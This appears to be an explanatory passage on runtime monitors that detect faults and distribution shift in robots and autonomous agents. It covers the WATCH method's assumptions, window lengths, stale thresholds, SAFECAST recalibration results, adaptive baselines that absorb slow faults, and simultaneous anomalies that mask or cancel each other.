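Suppose a robot's residuals are about 1 on smooth floors and 3 on rough ones, and 10% of its normal data comes from rough floors. A residual of 3 then has a p-value of about 0.1. If the robot moves to a building where half the floors are rough, the combined weight of the rough-floor cases rises to half the total, and the p-value becomes 0.5. The monitor can still detect a damaged wheel that produces a residual of 5, because 5 is extreme with either set of weights.

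In a test on the medical data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of people after 500 cases without making the predictions less reliable. On average, the ordinary martingale raised an alarm and WATCH did not. In a test with photographs, slight brightening set off the ordinary martingale but not WATCH. WATCH did raise an alarm when the brightening was severe and only 30% of the images were unaltered.

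### When the agent's actions change its data

WATCH's guarantee depends on assumptions that an agent breaks. The p-values must be independent, and an early version of the central theorem did not assume enough to ensure this. Prinster and colleagues later found a counterexample with three observations and added a condition called "bag sufficiency", under which the next value may depend on the past values but not on their order. Their test for covariate shift makes the stronger assumption that the cases are independent draws.

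The order of an agent's states matters. An agent that has passed positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line will probably reach 5 next, but one that passed them in reverse will probably reach 0.

The residuals of an accurate dynamics model come closer to meeting the condition, because the model has removed the predictable part of the movement. But a robot that drives onto a rough floor will stay there for a while and produce many large residuals in a row. Detectors that use overlapping windows make this worse. If every p-value were repeated ten times, the simple bet would multiply the gambler's wealth in normal conditions by an average of 7.9 every ten steps instead of 1, and the limit on false alarms would no longer hold.

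A safer choice is to compute one p-value per episode from the highest score in it. Episodes that start under the same conditions, with an unchanged policy, may be close to independent. The simple bet then needs at least 12 episodes to raise an alarm, which is acceptable for worn brakes but not for hail that begins during a drive. A car would also need a threshold within each drive.

An agent's actions also make WATCH's diagnosis less reliable. If the inputs are the current state and action and the outcome is the next state, changed dynamics are what the paper calls concept shift. WATCH uses two tests and tells concept shift from covariate shift by which one raises an alarm, but in an agent each alarm pattern can have another cause.

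| Alarm from the input test | Alarm from the error test | WATCH's diagnosis | Another possible cause in an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | mild covariate shift | a sensor with a constant offset |
| yes | yes | extreme covariate shift | a slippery road that made the car skid into unfamiliar states |
| no | yes | concept shift | a sensor that drifts while its readings stay in the normal range |

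The first row is the most worrying. When the position sensor on the line added 5 to every reading, the residual disappeared after one step, so WATCH would probably treat the new readings as a mild shift, adapt to them and raise no alarm. An agent that uses this method should therefore raise an alarm whenever the input test detects a shift, unless something else confirms that the sensor works. This would bring back some of the unnecessary alarms that WATCH was designed to avoid.

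WATCH's error test requires the true outcome of each prediction. An agent can meet this requirement more easily than a hospital can, because the agent observes the next state one step later, while a hospital may wait days to learn whether a patient had an infection.

### How long should the window be?

A longer window can detect a smaller fault but takes longer to fill. The table gives the shift, in standard deviations of a single score, that a monitor detects half the time once the fault fills the window. It assumes a false positive rate of 0.1% per check and independent, normally distributed scores.

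| Window | Used alone | Used with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| 10 steps | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 steps | 0.31 | 0.34 |

The long window is slow even for large faults. If every score rises by 1, the ten-step window detects the change after about ten steps, but the 100-step window takes about 31 because earlier normal readings dilute its average. Running all three windows removes the need to guess the size of the fault in advance. It takes more computation, but the Bonferroni correction reduces each window's sensitivity by only about 10%. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest a "hierarchical pyramid" of window lengths for future work on DEXTER.

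### Thresholds that go out of date

Calibration is valid only for the policy and environment in which it was done. A software update that makes a car take corners faster will change its normal scores even if nothing is wrong. If the threshold was set for a false positive rate of 1% and normal scores then rise by one standard deviation, the rate becomes 9%. If normal scores instead fall by one standard deviation, false alarms almost disappear, but the monitor detects only 37% of faults that raise the score by three standard deviations, down from 75%. Operators will soon complain about extra false alarms, but they may not realise that the monitor has become less sensitive. Testing it with deliberate faults after each update would reveal the change.

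A policy update affects some detectors more than others. RIQN learned its forecasts under one policy, so any change in the agent's behavior can make them wrong. PEDM predicts what follows a given action, regardless of how the agent chose it. But PEDM also needs new data if the updated policy visits states that were rare in its training data.

Designers can try to prepare for changes in the environment by including them in the calibration data. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested this with SAFE, the failure detector that uses a robot model's internal features. They added unrelated objects to scenes and reworded instructions, for example "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl", then ran the robot again. They used the extra runs to train the detector, set its threshold, or both.

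The table shows F1 scores on tasks with further changes, averaged over nine thresholds.

| Robot and model | Always predict failure | SAFE | Extra calibration only | Extra training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, π0 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Simulated, OpenVLA | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Real, π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Real, π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

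Extra training helped more than extra calibration in every row. On the real robot with π0, all versions scored lower than a program that always predicts failure. Such a program gets a high F1 when most runs fail, but the low scores still mean the detector missed many failures at most thresholds.

The average also includes target false positive rates from 10 to 90%, which are higher than most operators would accept. At targets of 2% and 5%, adding the new runs only to the calibration data lowered F1 in all four settings. A likely reason is that successful runs in cluttered scenes had higher scores and raised the threshold, so the detector missed more failures. The data for π0 on the real robot were also too scarce for such strict targets, because there were at most 23 successful calibration runs, and the smallest p-value these allow is about 4%.

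Rajaprakash and colleagues found that the detector generally did worse when they pooled a wider range of changes, including different lighting and textures, than when they pooled only extra objects and reworded instructions. They acknowledge that the method does not restore the conformal guarantee under arbitrary shifts, and that changes they did not include may still degrade detection.

### A monitor that learns to accept a fault

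Recalibrating continuously keeps a threshold up to date, but the monitor may gradually come to treat a slow fault as normal. Suppose a monitor compares each score $s_t$ with a moving baseline $b_t$ and then shifts the baseline slightly towards the score:

$$b_{t+1} = b_t + \lambda\,(s_t - b_t)$$

If a fault raises the score by $g$ at every step, the gap between score and baseline grows only until it reaches $g/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and a fault that adds 0.005 standard deviations per step, the gap never exceeds half a standard deviation. After 2,000 steps, the score is ten standard deviations above its original level, but the monitor still does not flag it.

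A smaller $\lambda$ makes such faults easier to detect but also slows adaptation to harmless changes. No value of $\lambda$ can distinguish worn brakes from a change of season if both raise the score at the same rate.

WATCH is less vulnerable because it stops adding cases to its calibration set once it starts adapting. From then on, it changes only the weights of the existing cases, so steadily growing errors remain visible. Before that point, new cases join the set, and early faulty cases can make later faulty ones look less unusual.

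Designers can also keep a second threshold based on the original calibration data and never update it automatically. If a car's scores exceed this fixed threshold but not the adaptive one, the car has changed slowly. An inspection, such as a braking test on a known surface, can show whether the change is harmless before anyone accepts the new scores as normal.

### Ice on the camera and the road at once

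Experiments that test a combined monitor on sensory and semantic anomalies at once are hard to find. Nasvytis and colleagues used the hailstorm to argue that one detector should ideally recognise both, but their experiments introduce them separately. They suggest combining DEXTER with PEDM in future work. *OOD-RL-Bench* also introduces one fault at a time and does not combine its detectors. Rajaprakash and colleagues change the scene and the instruction together, but both changes alter what the robot's policy receives, not how the world responds to its actions.

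Results from separate tests may not hold when anomalies occur together, because one can hide another. Suppose a slippery road raises a car's average residual by two standard deviations. If ice on the sensors also triples the standard deviation, the same rise is only two-thirds of the new standard deviation. The monitor will raise an alarm for the noise, but the operator may not learn about the road. The car's response to the noise can also hide the slippery road. If the car slows to walking pace, it may brake so gently that the tyres never slip.

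A useful experiment would therefore compare four conditions: no anomaly, a sensory one, a semantic one, and both together. It would also count how often the monitor detects each anomaly separately. Suppose a camera detector catches 90% of its faults, a dynamics detector catches 60%, and their misses are independent. When a hailstorm causes both faults, at least one detector raises an alarm 96% of the time, but both do only 54% of the time.

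Two anomalies can even cancel each other. On the line, a wind that pushes the agent 0.1 to the right at each step and a sensor drift of 0.1 to the left at each step are each easy to detect alone. If both begin together, the reading stays at zero and so does every residual. After 50 steps, the agent is five units from the position its sensor reports, and detectors that use only this sensor cannot reveal the error, however they are combined.
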